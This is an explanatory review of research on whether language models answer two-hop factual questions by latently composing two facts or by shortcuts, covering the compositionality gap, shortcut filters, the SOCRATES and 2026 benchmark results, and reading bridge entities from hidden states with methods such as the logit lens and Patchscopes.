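# Internal evidence that a language model composed facts or used a shortcut on a single multi-hop question

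## Two-hop questions and the ways a model can answer them

A two-hop question is one whose answer follows from two facts linked by an entity the question doesn't name. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how language models handle such prompts, for example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer follows from the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers write each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity, here (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), or in general (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). The question names the head entity e1 (Imagine) but not the bridge entity e2 (John Lennon) or the answer entity e3 (Yoko Ono). The first hop goes from e1 to e2, and the second goes from e2 to e3.

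The notation treats a relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). But a real relation can have more than one correct object, as with Lennon, who married twice. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only facts that have one correct object or one that is much better known than the others.

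A model can write "the performer is John Lennon" before answering, which makes the intermediate step visible. It can also output "Yoko Ono" immediately. Researchers call this latent composition if the model recalled Lennon internally and used that to reach Ono, but it may have reached the answer some other way.

### What a right answer leaves open

The output "Yoko Ono" looks the same whether the model first identified Lennon or linked the song directly to Ono, and plenty of text about Imagine mentions them both. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) meant to measure composition gives credit in either case. Two models could each get 60 questions right out of 100 even if one composed facts on 55 of them and the other on only 35, with memorised links supplying the rest. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, reports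 that performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed such direct links.

The route also matters outside benchmarks. A developer who corrects one fact in a model wants every answer that depends on it to change too. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls complex facts whole instead of inferring them, editing the underlying single facts will never be enough.

Wrong answers need some sorting before they bear on composition at all, since a model may simply lack one of the two facts. The interesting failures are those where the model correctly completes "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" and still misses the combination. Ofir Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap. As a ratio:

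gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

One minus the gap is the model's latent composability, provided that the model writes down no intermediate steps.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each, including one that went from a book to its author's year of birth. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Press and colleagues had found no decline with size in the older GPT-3 family. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o from the same generation. The lower figure is weak evidence about latent composition, because o4-mini had a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens and could write e2 down.

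The gap also counts only failures. A model that has memorised a link between Imagine and Yoko Ono can answer the question about Imagine correctly without composing the two facts, so a model with a small gap may still compose little.

### Three routes to the same answer

Such benchmarks aim to measure latent composition, in which a model answers by combining two separately stored facts. A model that can do this should be able to combine facts that never appeared together in its training data.

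A memorised association lets a model answer without using e2. Imagine and Yoko Ono appeared together often enough in training that the model links them directly. The link is specific to this pair, so it does not help with an obscure song. It can also produce the answer when part of the question is missing, so Biran and colleagues discard any item that a model still answers this way, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono. A looser kind of association links the answer to the question's wording, so the model names some very famous spouse even for "The spouse of the performer is", which mentions no song. *Opening the Black Box* describes work on fact editing that traced failures to "shortcut neurons", units that encode a direct link from the first entity to the last.

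The third possibility is that a model learns a direct mapping from e1 to e3, a general rule that works on new items and never computes e2. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks goes from a landmark to the capital of its country, for instance from Taq-i Kisra through Iraq to Baghdad. A model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. If landmarks tend to differ from the right capitals by roughly the same vector, the model can get from a landmark to its capital by adding that vector, without representing "Iraq" along the way. Khandelwal and Pavlick found the faintest traces of the intermediate entity in the tasks that came closest to this pattern. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models split a query into its hops or encode the combined relation directly.

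A direct mapping can sensibly be labelled a shortcut, since e2 plays no part in the answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) uses the word for a one-layer solution of two-hop reasoning that does without step-by-step inference. Tests that catch memorisation miss a direct mapping. It doesn't need e1 and e3 to co-occur in the training text, so filtering for co-occurrence doesn't rule it out, and neither does success on unseen questions. Editing a fact should distinguish it from composition. If an edit gives Iraq a different capital, a model that composes should name the new city when a question starts from Taq-i Kisra, whereas a direct mapping should still produce Baghdad.

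A model can also use both routes on the same question. Yang and colleagues think a model probably combines several pathways, rather than a single algorithm, to make a prediction. These pathways range from shallow matching of words that often occur together to something like real multi-hop reasoning. They note that the pathway they study may not be the one that contributes most to the output. If the memorised link contributes most of the support for the answer "Yoko Ono" and the recall of Lennon contributes a little, neither "composed" nor "shortcut" describes the item properly.

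An item label, meaning a verdict or a probability that one model answered one question by latent composition, may therefore have to express a degree. A label of 0.6 could then mean either a 60% chance that the model composed or that composition contributed 60% of the answer. More data might move the probability towards 0 or 1, but it would not change the size of the contribution.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

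Looking for Lennon inside a model requires knowing how the model processes text. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly using the vectors of earlier tokens but never those of later ones. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses its next token from these probabilities.

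In the Lennon prompt, the model has already read "the spouse of the performer of" when it reaches "Imagine", so it can identify Lennon at that token. The result must then reach "is", the last token, where the model produces the answer. The model must do all of this in one pass through its layers, using only the prompt and its trained weights.

Three methods read hidden states without altering them. The logit lens applies the output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the model, which gives the words the model would favour if processing stopped there. It computes p = softmax(W·h), where h is the hidden state, W is the output layer's matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict, for example, which of fifty singers a prompt concerns. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues,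 2024) copies a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. Biran and colleagues use a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. If the state from "Imagine" goes into the placeholder and the model starts to describe John Lennon, they count e2 as found.

Each of these methods has a weakness. The logit lens does poorly in early layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it systematically biased towards some words until the end of the network. A probe can predict only the classes it was trained on. With Patchscopes, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the computation after the insertion can add information, so a good description of Lennon may include details that the copied state did not hold.

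In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state during the computation and measure how the answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Copying a state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run can change the answer from Rome to Paris, which is evidence that the copied state carried the information that distinguishes the two.

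### What the word "composed" requires

A label on the Lennon item could mean any of three things. The weakest is presence, which means that the hidden states contain e2. The next is use, which means that the model drew on e2 to arrive at e3. The third is dependence, which means that the answer would have been different if e2 had been different.

The presence of the bridge entity, e2, is the easiest to test for, but it doesn't show on its own that the model composed the two facts. A model processing a famous song may well recall the singer along with other things about the song, yet get the answer from a memorised link. Biran and colleagues also detected e2 inside models on many questions that the models got wrong. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes recovered it at the last token of e1 in 49% of the correctly answered questions and in 48% of those that the model missed despite knowing both single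 facts. The gap was larger in LLaMA 2 7B (56% and 41%), so presence can be informative in some models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that even when a model retrieves the bridge entity, its higher layers often don't use it.

Latent composition means recalling e2 and using it to reach e3, so saying that a model composed an answer means claiming that it used e2. Claiming that the answer depended on e2 is stronger. Suppose that composition and a memorised link both lead to Yoko Ono. If Lennon is removed from the hidden states, the memorised link may still produce her name, even though composition contributed to the original answer. A failed test of dependence therefore doesn't settle whether the model composed the answer when more than one route was active.

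A passed test is much better evidence if the intervention altered only e2 and the answer changed in the right direction. Yang and colleagues' running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the singer is Stevie Wonder. If the intervention replaces him with Michael Jackson in the hidden states, a model that composes the facts should name Katherine Jackson. If it merely disrupts the answer, the state mattered, but it remains unclear whether the model applied the second fact to the person it had recalled.

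### One question and the average over many

Most published evidence concerns averages. Yang and colleagues ran two tests on LLaMA-2 models using 45,595 two-hop prompts. In the first, they checked whether the model's internal recall of e2 rose when they changed the prompt from describing someone else to describing e2. In the second, they checked whether changing a hidden state to strengthen that recall brought the model's output closer to its output for the corresponding one-hop prompt, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both tests were positive in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each were an independent coin toss.

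The excess over 25% is good evidence that the pathway exists, but it does not show whether the model composed on a particular prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that every composed prompt passes both tests and every other prompt passes at the chance rate of 25%. The observed 40% then implies that the model composed on 20% of all prompts and that another 20% passed by luck, so a prompt that passed would have only a 50% chance of being a composed one.

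Averaging over narrower groups helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues sorted their prompts into 52 types, such as "president of anthem's country". With the largest model and one version of the first test, both tests were positive in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the types. Khandelwal and Pavlick found tasks where nearly every item behaved alike. In the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, almost no item asking for the birth year of a film's director left a trace of the director, whereas almost every item asking for the Spanish for a word's opposite left a trace of the English opposite. For these tasks, knowing the task is nearly enough to predict whether an item left a trace of the intermediate answer, but it helps little for "add 100, then double", where items spread across the whole range.

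Khandelwal and Pavlick score each item by the best reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) that the logit lens gives the intermediate entity, e2, in any layer. Among items where the model got both hops and the combination right, 82% scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The scores of the other 18% could reflect either a mixture of routes or an imprecise reading of a single route. A score near zero is also inconclusive because, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge, current methods decode only some of what a model represents. The model may represent e2 in a form that the logit lens misses.

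## Tests on the model's answers: knowledge checks, shortened prompts and co-occurrence counts

Researchers can look for shortcuts without reading hidden states, even in commercial models whose internals are closed. They ask the model related questions, or search text like its training data, and discard two-hop questions it may have answered without e2. Most methods for reading or changing hidden states also rely on such filters to decide which questions count as composed, so errors in the filters carry over into those methods.

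### Checking the two single facts

The knowledge check, already used to measure the compositionality gap, tests the model on each of the two facts separately. It helps in interpreting right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model misses either fact, a right answer to the two-hop question is suspicious, since a model can't combine facts it doesn't know. A missed fact doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, though, because a model may fail on one wording of a fact and succeed on another.

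Studies differ in how strictly they apply the check. When a model got a question wrong, Biran and colleagues required it to know both single facts, but when it got the question right, they tested only the first hop. Their set of correct answers can therefore include questions whose second fact the model could not produce by itself, where shortcuts are likely. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) counted a question towards a model's score only if the model answered each of its single facts correctly. Each model is then scored on its own set of questions, so a higher score may partly reflect an easier set.

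Passing a knowledge check shows that the model could have composed the facts, but it does little to rule out a shortcut and may even make one more likely. The facts a model reliably answers correctly tend to be about famous entities, which texts are more likely to mention together. For example, a model that can say who performed "Imagine" was probably also trained on many texts that mention both the song and Yoko Ono.

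### Removing part of the question

Biran and colleagues used two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" (without e1) and "The spouse of Imagine is" (without r1), to test whether the model needs the whole question. They started from 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and filtering with these prompts removed 10% to 14% of them, depending on which of six models they tested. These percentages are of all the questions, including those the models answered wrongly, so the share among correctly answered questions could be much higher.

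A correct answer is clearer evidence of a shortcut when the prompt omits "Imagine" than when it omits "the performer of". A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono can rely only on the wording and her fame. Songs don't have spouses, so a model given "The spouse of Imagine is" might interpret the phrase as a garbled question about the singer, recall Lennon and then recall his wife. It would have composed the two facts, but the filter would exclude the question as a shortcut.

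The opposite error, keeping a question that the model can answer by a shortcut, arises because Biran and colleagues looked only at the model's most probable continuation. Suppose that the model, given "The spouse of Imagine is", assigns 35% to some other name and 30% to Yoko Ono. The question passes the filter, although a direct link between the song and Ono already gives the answer substantial probability. Comparing the probability of "Yoko Ono" across the full and shortened prompts would detect this partial support, and it would suit graded item labels better than yes-or-no ones. The filter can also miss a direct mapping that depends on the question's wording. If a model has learned to go straight from a landmark to the capital of its country, but only when the question contains the whole phrase "the capital of the country of", then deleting part of the phrase disables the mapping, and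 the model appears to have composed the answer.

### Removing part of the supporting text

Deletion tests are older than the study of latent composition. Researchers first used them on questions that come with the text needed for an answer. HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 such questions, pairs each question with ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Answering should require two of these paragraphs, and the other eight are distractors.

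Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a system that read each paragraph separately and gave the answer from whichever one looked most promising. It could not combine two paragraphs, yet it scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The best systems at the time scored less than three points higher. When Min and colleagues kept just five tokens of each question, starting with the question word, the score fell only to 52. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87, and those missing one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82.

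Min and colleagues also sorted 100 questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Many of the others could be answered by looking for the type of thing the question asked for. For example, one question asked for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal.

These results showed that a system could do well on HotpotQA without connecting facts, but not how much ordinary systems did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* Their test runs a model twice on each question, each time removing one of the two supporting facts, and keeps the answer in which the model is more confident. If that answer is right, the model could have answered the question without connecting the facts. XLNet, a strong language model of the period,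 scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 points of this to connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler model. As a check, they ran the test on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the test as on the original questions, as expected, since it could not connect facts across paragraphs.

The 17.5 points are the model's score minus what it could score with one fact missing. The subtraction counts a question as disconnected even if the model connects the facts when it has both and guesses the answer only when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the test also unfairly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact and connects it properly. This matters more now than in 2020, because a modern model still knows that Lennon performed "Imagine" when the paragraph saying so is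 deleted.

Larger models may also use shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, added false but plausible chains of facts to the supporting text and found that F1 fell by up to 45% in relative terms. They concluded that large language models still avoid multi-hop reasoning, in subtler ways than earlier models did. The drop only partly supports this conclusion, because a model that does follow chains of facts can also follow the wrong one.

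### Searching the training text

When the facts come from memory, there is no paragraph to remove, so researchers look for documents from which the model could have learned a direct link. In the co-occurrence test, they search a large body of text for documents that contain both e1 and e3, and discard the question if they find any. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually search open collections instead.

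Compositional Celebrities is a set of 8,693 two-hop questions about famous people, from the study in which Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap. In Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, e1 and e3 appear together for 7,415 of the questions, or 85.30%. A model trained on similar text could have learned a direct link between e1 and e3 for most of the set, but the count doesn't show how often GPT-3 or any other model did.

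The test can give both false positives and false negatives. A long document may mention Imagine near the top and Yoko Ono several pages later, in an unrelated passage from which no model would learn a link. The test can also miss a co-occurrence because the stand-in corpus lacks a document that was in the real training data, or because a text calls an entity by a name that the search doesn't cover.

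In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov and colleagues used a filter that takes less computation than searching text. They dropped a question if Wikidata directly linked e1 and e3, or if an entity's name appeared inside the name of an earlier entity in the chain, which could give away the answer. But two entities can appear together in thousands of articles without a direct link in Wikidata, so this filter should let through more memorised pairs than a text search would. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, judged the earlier evidence on latent two-hop reasoning mixed and inconclusive, and turned to invented facts, which can't have appeared in a model's earlier training.

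### SOCRATES

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, first posted in 2024 by Yang and a second team, is the most thorough attempt to remove shortcuts from questions about real facts. A typical question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer without working out the year, 1984, because Johansson and the United States appear together in many documents or because the United States is a safe guess. The team removed cases where a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match between names. They also excluded questions whose e1 and e3 (here, Johansson and the United States) appeared together in a corpus of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' training data. The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions of 17 relation types.

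The team tested 41 models. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest available, correctly answered 7.6% of the questions whose single facts it knew, a measure called latent composability. When it could write out the steps, the figure was 92.8%. The model could therefore combine the facts in writing but seldom did so internally. Latent composability was about three times higher on a version of the dataset prone to shortcuts.

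The factor of three gives an upper estimate of about two thirds for the share of right answers that came from shortcuts. Questions whose e1 and e3 appear together tend to concern well-known entities, and well-known facts may be easier for a model to compose as well as to link directly. The filter removes both effects, so the factor of three doesn't measure shortcuts alone.

The 7.6% average also combines very different results for different types of bridge entity. GPT-4o's latent composability was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. If every question counts equally, country questions made up at most 9% of those counted, because 9% of the questions at 84.5% would already produce the whole 7.6%. The same model would have scored higher on a benchmark with a larger share of country questions, so reweighting by question type matters for any corrected score.

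The result for countries could mean that models are good at recalling a country and using it, or that they have learned direct mappings, for example from a university to some attribute of its country, which the co-occurrence filter doesn't remove. To help decide between these explanations, the team applied Patchscopes, which uses a model to put one of its own hidden states into words, to Mistral 7B. Representations of e2 formed more often for the question types with higher latent composability, which favours real recall. Because this compares question types, it doesn't show which individual country questions the model composed. A hidden state about a university may also well contain its country even if the model doesn't use it.

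### Scores in 2026

SOCRATES tested older models, and its headline figure no longer describes the best systems. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested several generations of models on new questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% and Opus 4 only 7%, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, despite being newer.

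The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on filler that Greenblatt added after the question, a count from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The model still doesn't write e2 down, so any composition is latent. A larger caveat is that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt prompted it to answer directly and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but he allows a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text.

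His precautions against shortcuts differ from those in SOCRATES. He wrote question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and he combined largely unrelated facts, such as a scientist's age at death and an element. He did not report searching training text. The unrelatedness is probably enough for most of the questions, since few documents mention both Tesla and radon. Some questions look less safe, such as one that asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. Almost any profile of West Virginia will include both its motto and the fact that it was the 35th state, so a co-occurrence filter would probably have removed that question.

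Greenblatt also found that scores depend heavily on the choice of facts. On a subset of two-hop questions about facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The rise for Opus 4 fits the idea that prominence helps a model compose facts, which is one reason not to attribute the whole threefold difference in SOCRATES to shortcuts.

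Detkov and colleagues report results from October 2026 on 15 open-weight models. They tested three of these, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of Wikidata facts with reasoning switched off. Although the models knew each individual fact, they correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of the four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the same chains with invented names, among 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. The models could not have used memorised links between invented names, so this result is good evidence that they can follow a chain. It also suggests that their errors from memory come more from difficulty recalling and combining stored facts than from difficulty combining facts in general.

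The three sets of results are hard to compare because they differ in which questions count and in what the researchers did about shortcuts:

| Test | Protection against shortcuts | Questions counted | Two-hop score without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES (2024) | Search of 4.8 billion documents, plus removal of guessable items | Both single facts known | GPT-4o: 7.6% |
| Greenblatt (2026) | Unrelated facts, many possible answers | All questions | GPT-4: 9.7%; Opus 4: 31%; Gemini 3 Pro: 60% |
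| *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) | No direct link in Wikidata | Every single fact known | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron: 37–64% |

The models in Greenblatt's row answered the same questions, and scores clearly improve from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. A higher number in one row than in another may reflect a better model, a weaker filter or an easier mix of relations. Greenblatt also counts a question as failed when the model lacks one of the facts, so his figures probably understate latent composability.

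Small models still do much worse, even when the text supplies every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks a question that requires using one of those statements to find a year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat the 33.3% that guessing would achieve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a successor to the models that Greenblatt tested, began rolling out in September 2026. It is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written steps, though it still does badly on some kinds.

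### From a filter to a verdict on one question

A failed filter is weaker evidence of a shortcut in models that are better at latent composition. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, the shortened prompt was enough to produce the answer. Given the full question, though, the model may still recall Lennon, and that recall may contribute most of the support for "Yoko Ono". Co-occurrence is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model could have learned a direct link. A model that almost never composes probably used the shortcut when one was available, but the same evidence doesn't settle the matter for a model that composes on most questions where no shortcut exists.

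Passing every filter doesn't show composition either, because the tests cover only the shortcuts that researchers thought to look for. In January 2023, for example, one forecaster doubted that by 2026 language models could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without written steps. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time. The question requires adding two separately recalled facts, so it isn't strictly a two-hop question, but the same difficulty applies. It had been public for years, and may have been in the models' training data along with its answer. Repeating the question doesn't rule this out, because a memorised answer would also be stable.

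Errors in the filters matter most when researchers use them to label questions as composed or shortcut, then test an internal method against those labels. In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions correctly. The filters flag 60 as possible shortcuts, but the model composed on 25 of these. Of the 40 that pass, it composed on 30 and answered the other 10 by a direct mapping or an undetected link. Labelling the 60 as shortcuts and the 40 as composed is therefore right for 35 + 30 = 65 questions. An internal method that always identified the true route would agree with the labels on only those 65 and would appear to be wrong on the other 35. Stricter filters would catch some of the 10 hidden shortcuts, but would also discard some of the 30 questions on which the model composed.

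## Reading the bridge entity from the model's hidden states

Filtering on a model's answers can make a shortcut less likely, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Reading the model's hidden states is more direct. If a model composes the answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", its hidden states should represent the bridge entity, e2 (here John Lennon), somewhere as it processes the prompt. Researchers have looked for e2 in models with 3 billion to a trillion parameters. How often they find it depends heavily on where they look and what they count as finding it.

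### Where to look and what counts as a hit

Two tokens matter in the Lennon prompt: "Imagine", where the model can first identify Lennon, and "is", where it produces the answer.

The right token for reading the bridge entity depends on word order. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which examines how models compose facts in several languages, uses a Korean question with the word order "Rod Laver's nationality's capital". A model can't identify Australia as the bridge until it has read "nationality", which comes after the name. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* likewise tracks the bridge entity (e2) at the token for the first relation.

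Biran and colleagues read both tokens with Patchscopes. They save the hidden state of "Imagine" after a given layer, insert it at some layer of a second run on the prompt of short descriptions, and sample three continuations. They repeat this for every combination of source and target layers, and count a hit if any continuation is about John Lennon. LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers, so each token of each question has about 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 chances to produce a hit.

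Other studies use different rules. *Bridge Routing Heads* counts a state as encoding e2 if the name appears anywhere in the text the model then generates, even in passing. Khandelwal and Pavlick use the logit lens, which gives probabilities for single tokens, so they can check only the first token of e2's name. The entity recall score that Yang and colleagues used in their interventions has the same limit. For Lennon, that token is probably "John", which fits many other people, and a state could clearly encode the singer without "John" ranking highly.

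### Decoding rates for right and wrong answers

Biran and colleagues removed questions with possible shortcuts, leaving 70,334 to 74,056 of their 82,020 questions for each of six models released in 2023 or 2024. From these they sampled up to 100 right answers and 50 wrong answers for each type of bridge entity, which gave 172 to 656 right answers and 202 to 595 wrong ones per model. They counted a wrong answer only if the model knew both single facts. The table shows how often Patchscopes recovered an entity at least once, with right answers before the slash and wrong answers after it.

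| Model | e2 at "Imagine" | e2 at "is" | e3 at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 41% / 36% | 73% / 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 34% / 37% | 71% / 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 37% / 25% | 74% / 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 46% / 46% | 86% / 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 75% / 67% | 80% / 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 66% / 42% | 77% / 52% |

Patchscopes found the answer entity, e3, much more often when the model answered correctly, as expected. For the bridge entity, e2, the difference was small or absent. In two of the six models, e2 was no more likely to be readable at "Imagine" when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

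Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and Patchscopes finds Lennon on one of them. At LLaMA 3 70B's rates, this hit raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 63 ÷ (63 + 57), or about 53%. The hit rates for right and wrong answers differ most in LLaMA 2 7B, where a hit raises the chance to only 58%. A miss is also weak evidence of a shortcut. Among right answers, Patchscopes failed to find e2 at "Imagine" on 25% of questions in Pythia 6.9B and 54% in LLaMA 3 8B. If every miss meant a shortcut, more than half of LLaMA 3 8B's right answers would be shortcuts, even after the filters had removed the ones that were easiest to catch.

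The Pythia models gave the fewest correct answers but had the highest rates for e2. This suggests that the rates depend partly on how easily a model can put its own hidden states into words, which is unrelated to how often it composes facts. The sampling also gives rare types of bridge entity more weight than an ordinary benchmark would, so these rates don't estimate results for a typical set of questions.

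### Why right and wrong answers are the wrong comparison

Biran and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, so the table doesn't show that decoding is useless for telling composed answers from shortcuts. The right answers include both composed ones and shortcuts, and the wrong answers include cases where the model recalled Lennon but failed to get from him to Yoko Ono.

Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, composing 50 of them and reaching the other 50 by a shortcut without recalling e2. Suppose it also gives 100 wrong answers, 50 of which failed only at the second hop. A perfect detector of e2 would find it in 50% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The detector would look worthless by the table's standard, even though it would correctly separate every composed answer from every shortcut among the right answers.

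A detector could score well in the table and still fail to separate composed answers from shortcuts. For example, a model might recall the singer whenever it recognises a song, but answer questions about famous songs from a memorised link. The detector would find e2 mostly on right answers, because those are the ones about famous songs, and it would label every shortcut as composed. Testing a detector properly requires questions for which the route is already known, and Biran and colleagues don't have that information for their questions. They also acknowledge that other pathways probably exist besides the one they studied.

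Khandelwal and Pavlick ran into a related problem. Averaged over all their tasks, the trace of e2 was much clearer when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. Within individual tasks, however, wrong answers often showed a strong trace too. They now attribute the overall difference to an imbalance in the data. Some tasks contributed more right answers than others, so the average partly reflected differences between tasks.

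### Bridges that form too late

The hidden states often contain e2 even when the answer is wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model fails in these cases because too few layers remain after it identifies e2. A model stores facts in particular layers, and in their results it typically identified e2 in the early layers and e3 in the middle to upper ones. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife.

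To test this, they used back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, reran the prompt with that state inserted at an earlier layer, and let the model finish. The state then passed through some of the layers a second time, which gave the model another chance to look up the second fact. On questions a model had got wrong, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and on which token they patched. For LLaMA 3 70B the figure was about 57%.

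These percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as a success if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 such pairs. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

The timing evidence is mixed as well. In four of the six models, e2 became readable at "Imagine" in a later layer on average when the answer was wrong. The gap was three layers in LLaMA 3 8B (8.9 for correct answers, 11.9 for wrong ones) and less than one layer in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, e2 appeared slightly earlier on wrong answers. Still, back-patching makes it plausible that many wrong answers are unfinished compositions, which is another reason to expect a readable e2 in both of the table's groups.

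### A score for each item

Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues used it, gives a yes or a no for each question. Khandelwal and Pavlick's reciprocal-rank score gives each item a number, which better suits a label that can take values between 0 and 1. The score is the reciprocal of e2's best rank in any layer and at any token from the question's subject to the end of the prompt. A score of at least 0.5 means that e2 ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary at least once, and a score below 0.1 means that it never reached the top ten. These two ranges covered 82% of items, and 77% to 85% in the four other models they tested.

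Whether the bridge entity appears in the hidden states depends strongly on the task. When asked for a word's opposite in Spanish, the model typically goes from "bogus" to "auténtico" through a visible "authentic". When asked for the birth year of a film's director, it typically goes from *Cape Fear* to 1942 with no sign of the director, Martin Scorsese.

The model was often right whether or not e2 was visible. Across the tasks that could be analysed, a task's average score accounted for about 22% of the variation in the model's accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a visible e2 was a poor guide to whether the model would succeed.

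The trace of e2 was more strongly related to how well a single vector addition could perform the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one vector that, added to the vector of the input word, would land near the vector of the answer in the output layer. They fitted it on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the addition worked, the fainter the trace of e2, with an r² of 0.65. Their explanation is that models compute such tasks directly, without passing through e2. The correlation in the four other models ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

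This is good evidence that something about the task determines whether e2 is visible. It is weaker evidence about which route the model took, and weaker still about single items. The 0.65 rests on twelve tasks, because the other six had fewer than ten usable items, and three of the twelve share the same first hop (finding a word's opposite). The prompts also never state the relations, so the model has to infer the task from ten worked examples, such as other films with the birth years of their directors. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose this format to avoid pushing the model towards composing. A model that skips the director in this setting might recall him when the question explicitly asks for "the birth year of the director of Cape Fear".

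### A direct route or a blind instrument

There are several reasons to suspect that the model did recall Scorsese, in a form that the logit lens can't read.

Names are harder to read from hidden states than ordinary words. The opposite of a common word is usually a single token, so if the model represents it, the logit lens should show it. A director's name takes several tokens, and the lens can show only whether the state favours the first, here perhaps "Martin". The two tasks with the clearest results therefore differ in how easily the intermediate answer can be read, and possibly also in the route the model takes.

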